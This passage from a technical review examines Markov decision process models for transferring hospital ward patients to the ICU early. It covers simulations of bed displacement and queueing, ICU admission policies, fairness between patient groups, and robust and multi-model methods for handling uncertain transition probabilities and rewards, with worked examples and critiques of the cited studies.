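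Proactive transfers happen only when a bed is free. If the ICU is full when a crashed, readmitted or directly admitted patient needs a bed, the simulation discharges the patient with the shortest remaining ICU stay (a demand-driven discharge). An early transfer never displaces anyone immediately, but it can take the last bed before another patient crashes. Doctors would find it harder to choose whom to discharge, because they do not know exactly how much longer each patient needs in the ICU.

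Simulating one policy takes a couple of hours on a laptop. With ten scores, there are 1,024 policies that either always or never transfer patients at each score, so testing them all would take months. Grand-Clément and colleagues tested the 11 threshold policies.

With the estimated transition probabilities, a lower threshold reduces both mortality and the average hospital stay, but it raises ICU occupancy, as described earlier. However, transferring only patients in the five highest groups, about a tenth of the total, does not significantly increase occupancy or demand-driven discharges. Patients discharged because of demand have usually completed 75% to 85% of their ICU stay.

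The lengths of stay in the paper help explain why transferring the sickest tenth of patients early adds so little crowding. These patients stay in hospital for an average of about 2 days after a proactive transfer and 12.54 days after a crash, and the simulation draws the fraction of the stay spent in the ICU from the same distribution for both. Six early transfers therefore use about as much ICU time as one patient who crashes. If roughly one in six of these patients would otherwise have crashed, moving all of them early adds almost no ICU days.

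For healthier patients, this saving is unlikely to offset the extra use. About 7% of patients at score 1 would have to crash for the two to be equal, and few do. The groups below score 6 are also much larger, so extending early transfer to each one would add many more patients.

This explanation relies on the assumption that a patient who would have crashed leaves much sooner if transferred early. But patients who crash may stay longer partly because they are sicker to begin with. Early transfer would then save fewer bed days than it does in the simulation.

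The fall in mortality also depends largely on the assumed death rates after a crash and after an early transfer, so the doubts about those estimates apply here too. Displacement does little harm in the simulation. It raises the chance of returning to the ICU to 18.13%, from 16.88% for other patients who came from the ward, and the paper specifies no increase in the risk of death. If early discharge is more dangerous than that, the simulation overstates the benefit of low thresholds.

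### Waiting for a bed instead of displacing a patient

Hospitals can also make a patient wait until a bed becomes free. Grand-Clément and colleagues simulated a second hospital with no demand-driven discharges. Patients who need the ICU when it is full join a queue, and whoever has waited longest gets the next bed. In every six hours of waiting, 6.84% of the patients in the queue die. Ward patients whom a policy selects for proactive transfer cannot join the queue.

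Mortality, length of stay and occupancy are all slightly worse than in the first hospital, but they change with the threshold in much the same way. The chance of queueing rises only slightly until the hospital starts transferring patients below the top five groups.

More proactive transfers add patients to the queue, but the queue becomes shorter on average because ICU stays are shorter and beds free up more often. The average queue length equals the rate at which patients join multiplied by their average wait. If 10% more patients join but the average wait falls by 20%, the queue is 12% shorter (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88).

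As explained earlier, the 6.84% figure may be mislabelled. If the true death rate in the queue is lower, the simulation exaggerates both the harm from a full ICU and the benefit of shorter waits. The shorter waits also depend on the same assumption about ICU stays as the first hospital's results.

### Keeping beds free for later patients

Bai et al. model the problem from the ICU's side, using an MDP for a 35-bed German ICU. Every hour, the ICU decides whether to admit an arriving patient and whether to discharge someone early. Patients arrive from planned surgery or from emergencies inside or outside the hospital, and none of them can wait.

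The model has only 2,664 states because it counts patients rather than tracking each one. A state consists of the number of low-severity patients, the number of high-severity patients and the type of arrival, if any. The computer works backwards from the end of a 168-hour period, much like value iteration, and finds the policy in about 30 minutes.

For the medical version of the model, Bai et al. assign each decision an increase in the risk of death, based on published studies and discussion with the ICU's manager:

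| Decision | Assumed increase in risk of death |
|---|---|
| Turn away a planned-surgery patient | 1 percentage point |
| Turn away an outside emergency | 3 points |
| Turn away an emergency from inside the hospital | 15 points |
| Discharge a low-severity patient early | 2 points |
| Discharge a high-severity patient early | 10 points |

They compare their MDP policy with a myopic rule that considers only the immediate cost, so it admits everyone while there are free beds and chooses the least harmful option once the ICU is full. The MDP policy sometimes keeps beds empty. If all the patients in the ICU are high-severity, it cancels planned surgery when nine or fewer beds are free and turns away outside emergencies when four or fewer are. It always admits emergencies from inside the hospital, which would include a patient who crashes on the ward.

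In simulations of one year, the policy reduced expected deaths due to bed shortages by 21%, from 24.5 to 19.3. Early discharges fell from 38.6% to 17.8% of arrivals, but the share of patients turned away rose from 14.5% to 32.6%. A few empty beds made a large difference, since average occupancy fell only from 97.4% to 94.7%.

Most of the patients turned away were waiting for planned surgery. By a rough calculation from the reported costs, the policy cancels more than four in five planned surgical admissions, compared with about half under the myopic rule. The model does not reschedule these patients, although in practice most would still need their operations. The result also depends on the assumption that cancellation raises the risk of death by only 1 percentage point. If the increase were about 2.5 points, the same policy would save no more lives than the myopic rule.

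Bai et al. tested errors of 50% in the assumed harms, which are too small to reach that point. They found the policy fairly robust to underestimating the harm of cancelled surgery. The policy performed worst when they overestimated the harm of turning patients away and underestimated the harm of early discharge.

The best financial policy, which minimizes cost alone, turns nobody away and discharges patients early instead, because cancelling surgery is the most expensive decision, at €9,200. It costs about €6 million less per year than the medical policy but leads to 9.2 more expected deaths. On the efficiency frontier between the two, the first steps away from the financial policy prevent about four deaths a year for roughly €370,000, whereas the last step to the medical policy costs €3.2 million and prevents between one and two.

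The MDP effectively assigns a value to keeping a bed free, and that value changes with the state of the ICU. Keeping the last bed free is more valuable when the other 34 contain high-severity patients who will stay for a long time than when several patients are nearly ready to leave. The single-patient Kaiser model cannot account for this difference, but the model of Bai et al. excludes ward patients who have not yet deteriorated, so it cannot recommend proactive transfers. A hospital could combine the two approaches, using an ICU model to estimate the current value of keeping a bed free and a patient model to decide who would benefit enough to justify using it.

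### Requesting beds before anyone needs them

Hospitals can also prepare for demand earlier. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (Cheng, Argon and colleagues, 2026) studies boarding, which is when patients remain in the emergency department after a doctor has decided to admit them. Hospitals usually request a bed only after that decision, and preparing the bed can take hours.

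Cheng and colleagues propose requesting beds for the department as a whole at regular intervals, such as every hour. Their model uses each patient's chance of admission and the likely time until a decision. Its penalties increase with the number of boarding patients, the number of prepared but empty beds and the square of the number of beds requested. The last term discourages sudden large requests.

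Even a simplified version has too many states to solve exactly, so they developed three approximate policies. One borrows the solution of a simpler MDP, and another uses reinforcement learning. The third treats beds like newspapers that a seller must order before knowing how many customers will come. In its simplest form, without a cost for making requests, this newsvendor rule orders enough beds for the chance of meeting demand to reach

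$$\frac{c_b}{c_b + c_e}$$

where $c_b$ is the cost of one boarding patient and $c_e$ the cost of one empty bed.

Suppose 20 patients are in the department. Each has a 30% chance of admission and, independently, a 50% chance of a decision within the next few hours, so each has a 15% chance of needing a bed in that time. If boarding is three times as bad as an empty bed, the target probability of having enough beds is 75%. Three beds would be enough with probability 65% and four with probability 83%, so the rule is to request four. Current practice would be to request none, because no doctor has admitted anyone yet. A rule that ignored timing would set the request at six, the average number of patients who will eventually need a bed.

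In simulations based on data from a large emergency department, early bed requests reduced average boarding time by 30% to 70% and the average stay of all emergency patients by 6% to 15%, while prepared beds stood empty for only a modest amount of time. The newsvendor rule gave the best balance between delays and empty beds. The reinforcement learning policy made steadier requests, which may matter more to a hospital that struggles with sudden peaks.

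The method works best when any bed suits any patient, as on a general medical ward. It would be harder to apply to an ICU that reserves beds for particular kinds of patients. But combining many uncertain predictions is still useful in intensive care, because it lets a hospital estimate how many beds it will need tonight without knowing which patients will need them. The hospital could use that estimate to raise the threshold for proactive transfer before the ICU fills up.

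### Fairness between groups

A policy that saves the most lives can still give some groups less access to intensive care. In the medical policy of Bai et al., emergencies from inside the hospital always get a bed, while the ICU turns away about two-thirds of other arrivals. The assumed harm is 15 points for these emergencies and 1 or 3 for the other arrivals, which is a reason to treat the groups differently. Similar gaps between men and women or between ethnic groups would be harder to justify, and average mortality would not reveal them.

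Hospitals can measure fairness in several ways, which can conflict. Demographic parity requires equal admission rates for all groups. Equal opportunity, adapted to ICU admission, requires equal admission rates across groups among patients who would benefit equally. A hospital could also compare the groups' death rates, although those depend on much more than who gets a bed.

Suppose two groups of 100 patients each compete for 60 beds. Intensive care would raise survival by 20 percentage points for 40 patients in group A and 20 in group B, and by 5 points for everyone else. Admitting the 60 patients who would benefit most saves 12 lives on average. This policy satisfies equal opportunity, but it admits 40% of group A and 20% of group B. Giving each group 30 beds would equalise the admission rates and so satisfy demographic parity, but it would save an average of 10.5 lives, 1.5 fewer than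 the first policy.

That calculation assumes the hospital measures benefit equally well in both groups. Suppose another 20 patients in group B would also gain 20 points, but their scores don't reflect it. The original policy still saves 12 lives and still appears to satisfy equal opportunity, yet it admits all the patients with the larger benefit in group A but only half of those in group B. A better score would let the hospital correct this unfairness by admitting 30 such patients from each group, while still saving 12 lives. Equalising admission rates with the old score would save about one fewer life.

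Such an error could arise with the Kaiser score, which partly reflects past transfer decisions. If clinicians used to transfer one group less readily, patients in that group could receive lower scores than equally ill patients in another. Using a single threshold for everyone would then preserve the difference in transfers. The Kaiser simulation cannot be used to check for this bias because its patients have a severity score but no sex, ethnicity or income.

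Modellers can handle fairness in the same way as bed limits. They can set a maximum difference between groups' admission rates, replace that limit with a penalty, and raise the penalty until the policy meets the limit. They can then measure how much the limit lowers expected survival. In the single-patient model, applying different penalties to different groups would give them different thresholds, so two patients with the same score could receive different recommendations. A hospital would have to justify that openly, and should first check whether the same score corresponds to the same risk and benefit in both groups.

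## Protecting the policy against errors in transition probabilities

The policies in the previous section are best only if the transition probabilities are right. Researchers estimate these from a limited number of patients, so they are bound to be at least slightly wrong, and a small error can change a recommendation. One safeguard is to choose a policy that still works reasonably well when the errors are unfavourable.

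### The robust problem

A nominal policy is the best policy for the estimated table of transition probabilities. To find a robust policy, modellers first choose an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, which contains every table they consider plausible. For each policy, they look for the table in the set that gives the lowest reward. They then choose the policy for which that lowest reward is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}}\ R(\pi, T)$$

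Here $R(\pi, T)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ if the true table is $T$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) relates such problems to a two-player game. The hospital chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then picks the table that makes that policy perform worst.

In the one-state example used earlier for rewards, waiting is worth 85 and a transfer 84, so the nominal policy is to wait. Suppose the records are also consistent with a crash probability of 0.025 instead of 0.02 and a recovery probability of 0.07 instead of 0.075. Waiting would then be worth

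$$\frac{0.025 \times 50 + 0.07 \times 100}{0.10} = 82.5$$

A hospital that waits could therefore earn as little as 82.5, while one that transfers earns 84 under either set of probabilities. The robust policy is to transfer, which earns 1 point less than waiting if the original estimates are right and 1.5 points more if the less favourable ones are.

When there are several scores, each round of value iteration must first find the least favourable probabilities for waiting, then compare waiting with transfer. For the invented patient with two severity scores, transfer is worth 79.2 and waiting at score 2 is worth 71.0. From best to worst, the possible results of a step are recovery (worth 100), score 1 (87.9), score 2 (79.2), a crash (50) and death (0). If each of the five probabilities for score 2 could be wrong by up to 0.02, the least favourable probabilities take 0.02 from each of the two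 best results, recovery and score 1, and add 0.02 to each of the two worst, a crash and death. This lowers the value of waiting to about 68.3.

### Rectangular and factor sets

The calculation can be impractically slow when the uncertainty set is arbitrary. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) cite proofs that even finding the worst result of one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The best policy may also need to use the patient's whole history. For some sets it has to choose between actions at random, and Grand-Clément asks how anyone would explain that to practitioners.

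Researchers therefore use sets with a simpler structure. Each row of the table contains the probabilities for one severity score, and in a rectangular set, the errors in each row are independent of those in the other rows. For example, the true crash probability could be above the estimate at score 9 and below it at score 8, or all ten rows could take their worst values together. Because the rows are independent, the computer can look for each row's worst values separately, as in the two-score example.

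Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, describe rectangular sets as quite conservative because they ignore relationships between states. If the records make patients with diabetes look more stable than they are, for example, the estimates for scores 6 and 7 will probably be wrong in the same direction. Goyal and Grand-Clément study a factor set instead, in which every row is a mixture of the same few patterns:

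$$T_{ij} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} u_i^{\ell}\, w_{\ell j}$$

Each factor $w_\ell$ is a complete list of probabilities for the next six hours, and $u_i^\ell$ is the share of factor $\ell$ in the mixture for score $i$. The shares add up to 1 for each score and are fixed, so only the factors are uncertain.

Suppose there are two factors, a mild course of illness with a crash probability of 0.5% and a grave one with 8%. If score 5 is 90% mild and 10% grave, its crash probability is 1.25%. If score 9 is 40% mild and 60% grave, its crash probability is 5%. If the true figure for the grave course is 10%, these probabilities rise to 1.45% and 6.2%. A single error therefore affects both rows of the transition matrix, each in proportion to its grave share.

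This link between the rows does not change a policy's worst result if the reward for each step does not depend on the next state, as in the Kaiser model. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang prove that the worst result of any policy over a factor set is then the same as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. With the invented factors, for example, a higher crash probability in the grave course is bad for patients at both scores, so an opponent who could choose a different version of the grave course for each score would still choose the higher probability for both. When a factor set gives milder worst cases than some other rectangular set, it does so only because its rows can vary less.

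### Building the sets from the Kaiser data

Grand-Clément and colleagues began with 95% confidence intervals for the estimated probabilities. For each score $i$, the intervals have the form

$$[\,\hat T_{ij} - \alpha_i,\ \hat T_{ij} + 2\alpha_i\,]$$

where $\alpha_i$ ranges from 0.04 percentage points at score 1 to 0.47 points at score 8. The sickest patients have the widest intervals because there are fewer of them. Every probability in a row has the same $\alpha_i$, so the interval for a rare event is very wide compared with the event's probability. The estimated chance of jumping from score 3 to score 9 is 0.07%, and its interval runs from 0 to 0.27%.

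The 95% applies to one row at a time. If the errors in the ten rows are independent, the chance that all ten sets of intervals contain the true probabilities is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

Next, the researchers looked for factors that reproduce the estimated table, using a method called nonnegative matrix factorisation. It finds the shares $U$ and the factors $W$ that make the squared differences as small as possible:

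$$\min_{U,\,W}\ \lVert \hat T - U W^{\top} \rVert^2$$

All entries must be zero or above. The shares for each score must add up to 1, as must the probabilities in each factor. The method can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists, so the researchers ran it from a million random starting points and kept the best result.

They used eight factors, the smallest number for which they could fit all 130 probabilities within their confidence intervals. With seven factors, 10 probabilities fell outside, and with six, 54 did. With eight factors, the average error is 0.06 percentage points and the largest relative error is 34%, again for the jump from score 3 to score 9.

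Neighbouring scores had similar mixtures, as one would expect if the factors reflect real features of illness. But using eight factors for ten scores simplifies the table only a little, since with the shares fixed, 96 numbers can still vary freely, compared with 120 if all the rows were independent. The factors also come from a numerical fit, so they need not correspond to age groups, diseases or anything else a doctor would recognise.

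The researchers tested three uncertainty sets:

- **The smallest set.** Each probability in each factor can be up to 0.04 points lower or 0.08 points higher than its fitted value. These limits come from score 1, which has the narrowest confidence intervals.
- **The empirical set.** The researchers drew 10,000 random tables from within the confidence intervals, fitted factors to each table and used the spread of the results to set the limits.
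- **The rectangular set.** Each row can vary within its own confidence intervals, whatever happens in the other rows.

The printed formula for the empirical set divides the spread by the square root of the number of random tables. Taken literally, the formula would shrink the set as more tables are drawn, even without new patient data. Anyone rebuilding the set should check that step.

### Mortality under random and worst-case errors

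For each threshold policy and each uncertainty set, Grand-Clément and colleagues found the table of transition probabilities that gives the lowest reward in the single-patient model. They then ran the hospital simulation with that table and, for comparison, with 20 tables drawn at random from within the confidence intervals.

| Tables used | Change in mortality | Change in average hospital stay |
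|---|---|---|
| 20 random tables | 3.84% on average, 8.82% at most | 1.04% on average, 2.79% at most |
| Worst cases in the smallest set | 18% to 23% higher | Up to 2.5% longer |
| Worst cases in the empirical set | 40% to 50% higher | Up to 5.0% longer |
| Worst cases in the rectangular set | 40% to 50% higher | Up to 5.0% longer |

The changes are relative to the results with the estimated table, so a 20% rise would take mortality from 4% to 4.8%. Of the 20 random tables, 8 made the results worse and 12 made them better. The figures in the first row are for the policy of transferring nobody, whose results varied the most. For other policies, the average change in mortality was as low as 3.00%.

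The worst cases may not be the worst for the hospital, because the researchers chose each table to give the lowest reward for a single patient. Once patients compete for beds, more of them could die under a different table from the same set.

Errors of less than a tenth of a percentage point can raise mortality by a fifth because death is rare in any six-hour period. About 2% of patients who stay on the ward die there, over an average of 13 to 14 six-hour steps, so the chance of dying is roughly 0.16% per step. The worst case in the smallest set adds 0.08 percentage points to the probability of death at every score, which is half of that 0.16%. Over a whole stay, this change alone adds about one death per 100 patients.

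In the rectangular set, the worst case raises the probability of death and lowers the probability of recovery at every score by the full amount the intervals allow. At score 8, this adds 0.94 percentage points to the probability of death in every step. Grand-Clément and colleagues consider such a coordinated error unlikely and trust the factor sets more. They expect the true worst case to lie between the results for the smallest set and the empirical set.

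The contrast may come more from the size of the sets than from their structure. In the smallest set, no probability can rise more than 0.08 points above its fitted value, while the rectangular set allows increases more than ten times as large at the higher scores. The researchers argue against this explanation because the worst-case tables from all three sets are about equally far from the original estimates. But for the factor sets, that distance includes the gap between the original table and its eight-factor approximation, which they found makes almost no difference to the results. The theorem from 2024 also suggests that size matters more than the links between rows.

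The 40% to 50% figure for the empirical set also depends on the number of factors. When the researchers repeated the analysis with seven factors, worst cases in both factor sets raised mortality by about 20%, and the smallest set gave higher mortality than the empirical one. The researchers say the two analyses lead to the same insights. That is true of the general pattern, but the analyses would give a hospital quite different estimates of how much mortality could rise in the worst case.

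The comparison between policies is more stable than the mortality figures. In the worst cases for the factor sets, lowering the threshold still reduces mortality, and transferring only the sickest tenth of patients still adds little to ICU occupancy. In the rectangular set, lowering the threshold from 11 (no transfers) to 8 even reduces occupancy. The researchers are suspicious of that result. Occupancy probably falls because, in their simulation, a patient who crashes uses about six times as much ICU time as one transferred early. If the worst case makes crashes much more common, each early transfer saves more bed time.

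### Why random testing looks reassuring

Researchers usually test a model with sensitivity analysis, in which they change the inputs and see how much the results change. When they change many inputs at random, most of the errors cancel out. If the death probability is too high for one score and too low for another, overall mortality hardly changes.

Random draws are also very unlikely to produce a coordinated error. Suppose that errors are independent and that, at each of the ten scores, the death probability is equally likely to be above or below its estimate. The chance that it is above at all ten is 1 in 1,024, so 20 random tables have about a 2% chance of including one where this happens. If the recovery probability must also be below its estimate at all ten scores, the chance for each table falls to about one in a million.

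Random testing can miss dangerous combinations of errors, and Grand-Clément and colleagues call it naive and potentially misleading. But in a Markov model, the sampling errors in different rows are roughly independent, so random tables give a fair idea of how far mortality is likely to differ from its estimate by chance alone. Worst-case analysis shows what could happen if the errors reinforce one another, as they might if they have a common cause, such as a change in the kinds of patients who come to the hospital.

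### Why the robust policy transfers more patients

Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that under their conditions the best robust policy is a threshold policy, like the best nominal one, and that its threshold is no higher. In the printed theorem they state that the robust threshold is strictly lower, but their proof does not establish this. If the uncertainty set is tiny, the two thresholds will usually be the same.

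The idea of the proof is simple. Suppose the nominal policy transfers patients at score $i$. Waiting is then worth no more than a transfer under the estimated probabilities. Those probabilities belong to the uncertainty set, so the worst case for waiting cannot be better:

$$\text{waiting, worst case} \;\le\; \text{waiting, as estimated} \;\le\; r_W + \lambda r_{PT}$$

A transfer always leads to the same state with the same reward, so its value, on the right, is the same for every table in the set. The robust policy therefore also transfers patients at score $i$.

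The full proof must also cover the decisions that follow if clinicians wait. It uses Goyal and Grand-Clément's finding that, in a factor set, a single table gives the worst result for a given policy from every starting score. The opponent therefore never has to choose between harming patients at score 3 and harming those at score 9.

The threshold theorem requires its conditions to hold for every table in the uncertainty set, which is harder to satisfy for larger sets. As explained earlier, one of these conditions is hard to reconcile with the Kaiser figures even for the estimated table. The conditions guarantee that both policies have a threshold. Even without thresholds, the robust policy transfers patients wherever the nominal policy does, because the argument above doesn't use the conditions.

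The calculations do not quite meet the theorem's assumption that the estimated table belongs to the uncertainty set. The two factor sets contain only mixtures of eight factors, and the original table is not exactly such a mixture. Strictly, then, the theorem compares the robust policy with the best policy for the approximate table. This probably matters little, since the original and approximate tables give almost identical rewards for every threshold.

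In the single-patient Kaiser model, the nominal threshold is 6 and the robust threshold is 5 for all three uncertainty sets. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that hospitals should be slightly more aggressive in transferring patients when the probabilities are uncertain, and they again describe the robust policy as more aggressive in the 2023 journal version. But with these groups of patients, lowering the threshold by one step is more than a slight change, because it raises the share of patients transferred early from 10.2% to 27.1%. Most of the additional patients have a fairly low risk, and the evidence that an early transfer helps them is weak.

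The choice of rewards can change the threshold more than uncertainty in the probabilities does. When the researchers raised the value of recovery after a proactive transfer from 180 to 200, the robust threshold for the smallest set appears to have fallen from 8 to 4. As a result, worst-case mortality under the robust policy fell from 5.73% to 4.78%.

### When caution means fewer transfers

The robust policy transfers more patients because the Kaiser model treats the outcome of waiting as uncertain but the value of a transfer as fixed. In reality, the value of a transfer is uncertain too, and the number the model uses depends in part on a doubtful figure of 0.09% mortality after a proactive transfer.

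Suppose that in the one-state example a transfer is probably worth 84 but could be worth as little as 81. The robust policy then depends on which uncertainties the modeller includes:

| What is uncertain | Waiting, worst case | Transfer, worst case | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 84 | Wait |
| Waiting only | 82.5 | 84 | Transfer |
| Transfer only | 85 | 81 | Wait |
| Both | 82.5 | 81 | Wait |

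The theorem covers only the second row. The policy would recommend moving these patients if the modeller left the transfer value out of the uncertainty set, and leaving them on the ward if the modeller included it, although the modeller could call the policy robust either way.

In a hospital example from Grand-Clément and colleagues, guarding against errors in the estimated probabilities reduces transfers. The manager described earlier, whose limit is an average ICU occupancy of 72%, chooses a threshold of 5 when relying on the estimates. Under the worst case in the smallest set, that policy would raise average occupancy to 74.0%. To stay below 72% even in the worst case, the manager must choose a threshold of 6, which gives 71.9% and transfers 10.2% of patients instead of 27.1%.

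The same uncertainty set therefore lowers the threshold from 6 to 5 in the single-patient model and raises it from 5 to 6 for the manager. In the single-patient model, less favourable probabilities make the ward more dangerous, which is a reason to move patients out of it. In the hospital, more patients also crash and need intensive care, which leaves fewer beds for early transfers under the limit.

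The exact threshold in this example needs checking. An appendix to the same paper lists a worst-case occupancy of 71.88% for what appears to be a threshold of 8, and 72.3% for a robust policy that transfers more patients. If 72.3% is the figure for a threshold of 6, the manager would have to transfer even fewer patients, so the change would be in the same direction.

The manager's caution also leads to more deaths in the simulation. A threshold of 5 results in fewer deaths than a threshold of 6, including in the worst case. The manager accepts the additional deaths to keep the ICU from becoming too full. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm a crowded ICU does, which the simulation may underestimate.

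### Are the worst cases too pessimistic?

One objection to robust policies is that they protect against events that will almost never happen. This protection uses ICU beds that other patients may need. A hospital that planned for the worst table of transition probabilities in a large set could fill its ICU with patients who would have recovered on the ward.

Grand-Clément and colleagues accept that the worst case may be unlikely, but reply that some of the worst-case values lie within the confidence intervals and are therefore as likely as the estimates. They also argue that when lives are at stake, it is useful to know how much worse the results could be if the estimates are slightly off, and that physicians should decide which risks are acceptable.

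Values near the middle of a confidence interval fit the data better than values at its edge, so the claim that they are equally likely is mistaken. For a normally distributed estimate, a value at the edge of a 95% interval fits about one-seventh as well as the estimate itself. For ten independent estimates, values at the edges of all ten intervals would together fit roughly 200 million times worse than the estimates themselves.

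Some of the worst-case probabilities fall outside the intervals. In the smallest set, the worst table for a threshold of 5 has five of its 130 probabilities outside. These violations are small. The largest is a probability 1.22 times $\alpha_3$ below its estimate, when the interval allows only $\alpha_3$. In the empirical set, 20 probabilities are outside, and the chance of staying at score 1 is about ten times $\alpha_1$ from its estimate, when the limit is at most twice $\alpha_1$. The researchers still regard both tables as plausible. Only the rectangular set, which they trust least, is designed to keep every probability within its interval.

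Their second argument is stronger. If an error too small to detect could raise mortality by a fifth, a hospital should know this before it relies on a predicted number of deaths. But patients can also die when the ICU has no bed for them, so the risk to life does not make early transfer the cautious choice.

In another respect, the worst cases are too optimistic. The confidence intervals measure only sampling error, the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. They leave out bias from sources such as confounding, mislabelled ward exits or missing patient history. Grand-Clément and colleagues mention hidden confounders as one reason to worry about the estimates, but make no separate allowance for them in their uncertainty sets.

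The resulting error can be large. In an earlier example, the true crash probability at score 8 rose from 4% to 6% once the hospital began to transfer everyone at score 9. The Kaiser intervals would allow a crash probability of at most 4.94% at score 8, so the robust policy would offer no guarantee against this realistic error. Collecting more data under the old policy would make the problem worse, because the intervals would shrink around 4%.

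Modellers can make the uncertainty set more realistic by looking for differences that sampling error cannot explain. With the Kaiser data, they could estimate a separate table of transition probabilities for each of the 21 hospitals, for each year, and for patients whose scores are rising or falling. If these tables lie outside the set, it is too small, and enlarging it to include them would protect the policy against errors the modellers have observed.

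## Other protections against uncertain rewards, models and data

The uncertainty sets in the previous section protect against errors in the transition probabilities of a single model. They do not help a hospital that is unsure of its rewards, or one whose records contain few examples of the recommended action. They also help little if conditions have changed since staff made the records. Researchers have developed methods for these problems, but have tested them mostly on drug doses, ventilators and artificial problems rather than on transfers from the ward to the ICU.

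### Choosing a policy for a range of rewards

If clinicians cannot agree on the value of a crash, the modeller can take a range of values and look for a policy that does acceptably across it. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compare two definitions of "acceptably". Let $V(\pi, r)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of plausible rewards. The worst-case criterion chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest:

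$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ V(\pi, r)$$

The minimax regret criterion chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', r) - V(\pi, r)\Big]$$

The regret, in square brackets, is what the hospital loses under reward $r$ by using $\pi$ instead of the best policy for that reward.

The two criteria can disagree. In the one-state example, 75% of patients who wait recover (worth 100), 20% crash and 5% die (worth 0). Suppose a transfer is worth 80 and clinicians variously value a crash at 20, 50 or 70:

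| Value of a crash | Waiting | Transfer | Regret of waiting | Regret of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 85 | 80 | 0 | 5 |
| 70 | 89 | 80 | 0 | 9 |

Transfer is the better choice under the worst-case criterion, because its lowest value is 80 and that of waiting is 79. Waiting is the better choice under minimax regret, because it falls at most 1 point short of the better action, while transfer can fall 9 points short. Choosing transfer gains 1 point in the first row but brings much larger losses in the other two.

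The worst-case choice also depends on where the reward scale starts. If the modeller adds 10 to every reward in the first row, waiting is worth 89 there and transfer 90. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the lowest value of waiting is now 85, so the worst-case criterion switches to waiting. Adding a constant to a row doesn't affect regret, but changing the row's units does. If the modeller multiplies the first row's rewards by 10, waiting has a regret of 10 there and transfer becomes the choice. Fixing recovery at 100 and death at 0 in every row prevents both problems.

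Minimax regret is harder to compute in large models. A step-by-step method like value iteration would make the imaginary opponent too strong by letting it pick a different reward at each step. Regan and Boutilier instead find the best policy against a short list of rewards, then search for the reward under which that policy has the most regret. They add that reward to the list and repeat. With only 11 threshold policies, a modeller could fill in a table like the one above.

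Clinicians may not need to agree on the exact value of a crash. Waiting and transfer are equally good when that value is 25, so the modeller only has to ask whether it is at least 25. Regan and Boutilier suggest posing such questions as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Clinicians would choose between a certain crash and a gamble with a 25% chance of recovery and a 75% chance of death. If they prefer the crash, waiting is best for every reward value still possible, so its regret is zero.

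These criteria protect against uncertainty about the size of the rewards, but they cannot add an outcome that the modeller left out or correct a wrong estimate of a transfer's effect. Some rules should limit the available actions instead of being written as rewards because, as Zhao warns, an algorithm can accept a large penalty if it gains enough elsewhere. For example, if a patient has refused intensive care, the modeller should remove transfer from the available actions.

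For ICU transfer, Grand-Clément and colleagues recomputed their results with different rewards but did not look for a single policy that does well across the range. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) come closer in a study of ventilators, *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, which uses past records to narrow the range of rewards. They accept a reward only if the resulting policy scores about as well as clinicians' past decisions and the records allow a reasonably precise estimate of that score.

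They applied this to the decision to take patients off a ventilator, using data from 6,883 ICU admissions. Their reward combined penalties for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, for reinserting the breathing tube, and for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. When the reward penalized only long ventilation, the policy differed so much from practice that the test data were only as informative about it as data from about two patients treated according to it. Searching for the nearest acceptable reward put small weights on the other two penalties and raised the equivalent number to 13, which is still far too few to show that a policy is safe.

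The accepted rewards mostly put a large weight on abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which favours leaving patients on it. Prasad and colleagues note that clinicians already tend to be too cautious about removing ventilators, so the method can reproduce that caution. One search ended with a slightly negative weight on the penalty for long ventilation, which, taken literally, rewards keeping patients on the machine. For ICU transfer, the method could reject any reward that leads to many more early transfers than doctors now make, whether or not those transfers would help.

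### Keeping several complete models

The previous section suggested estimating a separate transition table for each hospital and enlarging the uncertainty set to include them all. A rectangular set would also include combinations of probabilities found at no hospital. Suppose the crash probabilities at scores 8 and 9 are 6% and 8% at one hospital and 3% and 12% at another. The set would allow 6% and 12% together, which is worse than the actual pair at either hospital.

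A multi-model MDP keeps each table whole. If $V_m(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $m$, and $w_m$ is the weight the modeller gives that model, the aim is to find

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{m} w_m V_m(\pi)$$

This gives the best average across the models. A more cautious modeller can instead maximise the lowest $V_m(\pi)$ or minimise the highest regret. Grand-Clément and colleagues attribute the multi-model approach to Steimle and colleagues (2018), who applied it to managing cholesterol.

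The policy is hard to compute because a patient's history contains clues about which model is right. Suppose two models describe two equally common kinds of illness that the severity score cannot distinguish. At score 8, waiting is worth 60 under model A and 85 under model B, and a transfer is worth 75. Under A, 40% of patients at score 7 rise to 8 by the next review, and 10% of those at score 9 fall to 8. Under B, the figures are 10% and 40%.

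A patient who has just risen to 8 therefore has an 80% chance of having illness A. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 85 = 65, so clinicians should transfer the patient. A patient who has just fallen to 8 has a 20% chance of having illness A, so waiting is worth 80 and clinicians should wait. Value iteration cannot find this policy because it assigns one value to score 8, whether the patient rose or fell to it. If the policy may use only the current score, the best action at 8 depends on how many patients of each kind reach it, and therefore on what clinicians do at the other scores.

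*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) classifies multi-model MDPs as NP-hard, whereas step-by-step methods can solve robust MDPs with suitable uncertainty sets. Grand-Clément and colleagues cite the difficulty of solving multi-model MDPs as a reason for using factor sets in the Kaiser model.

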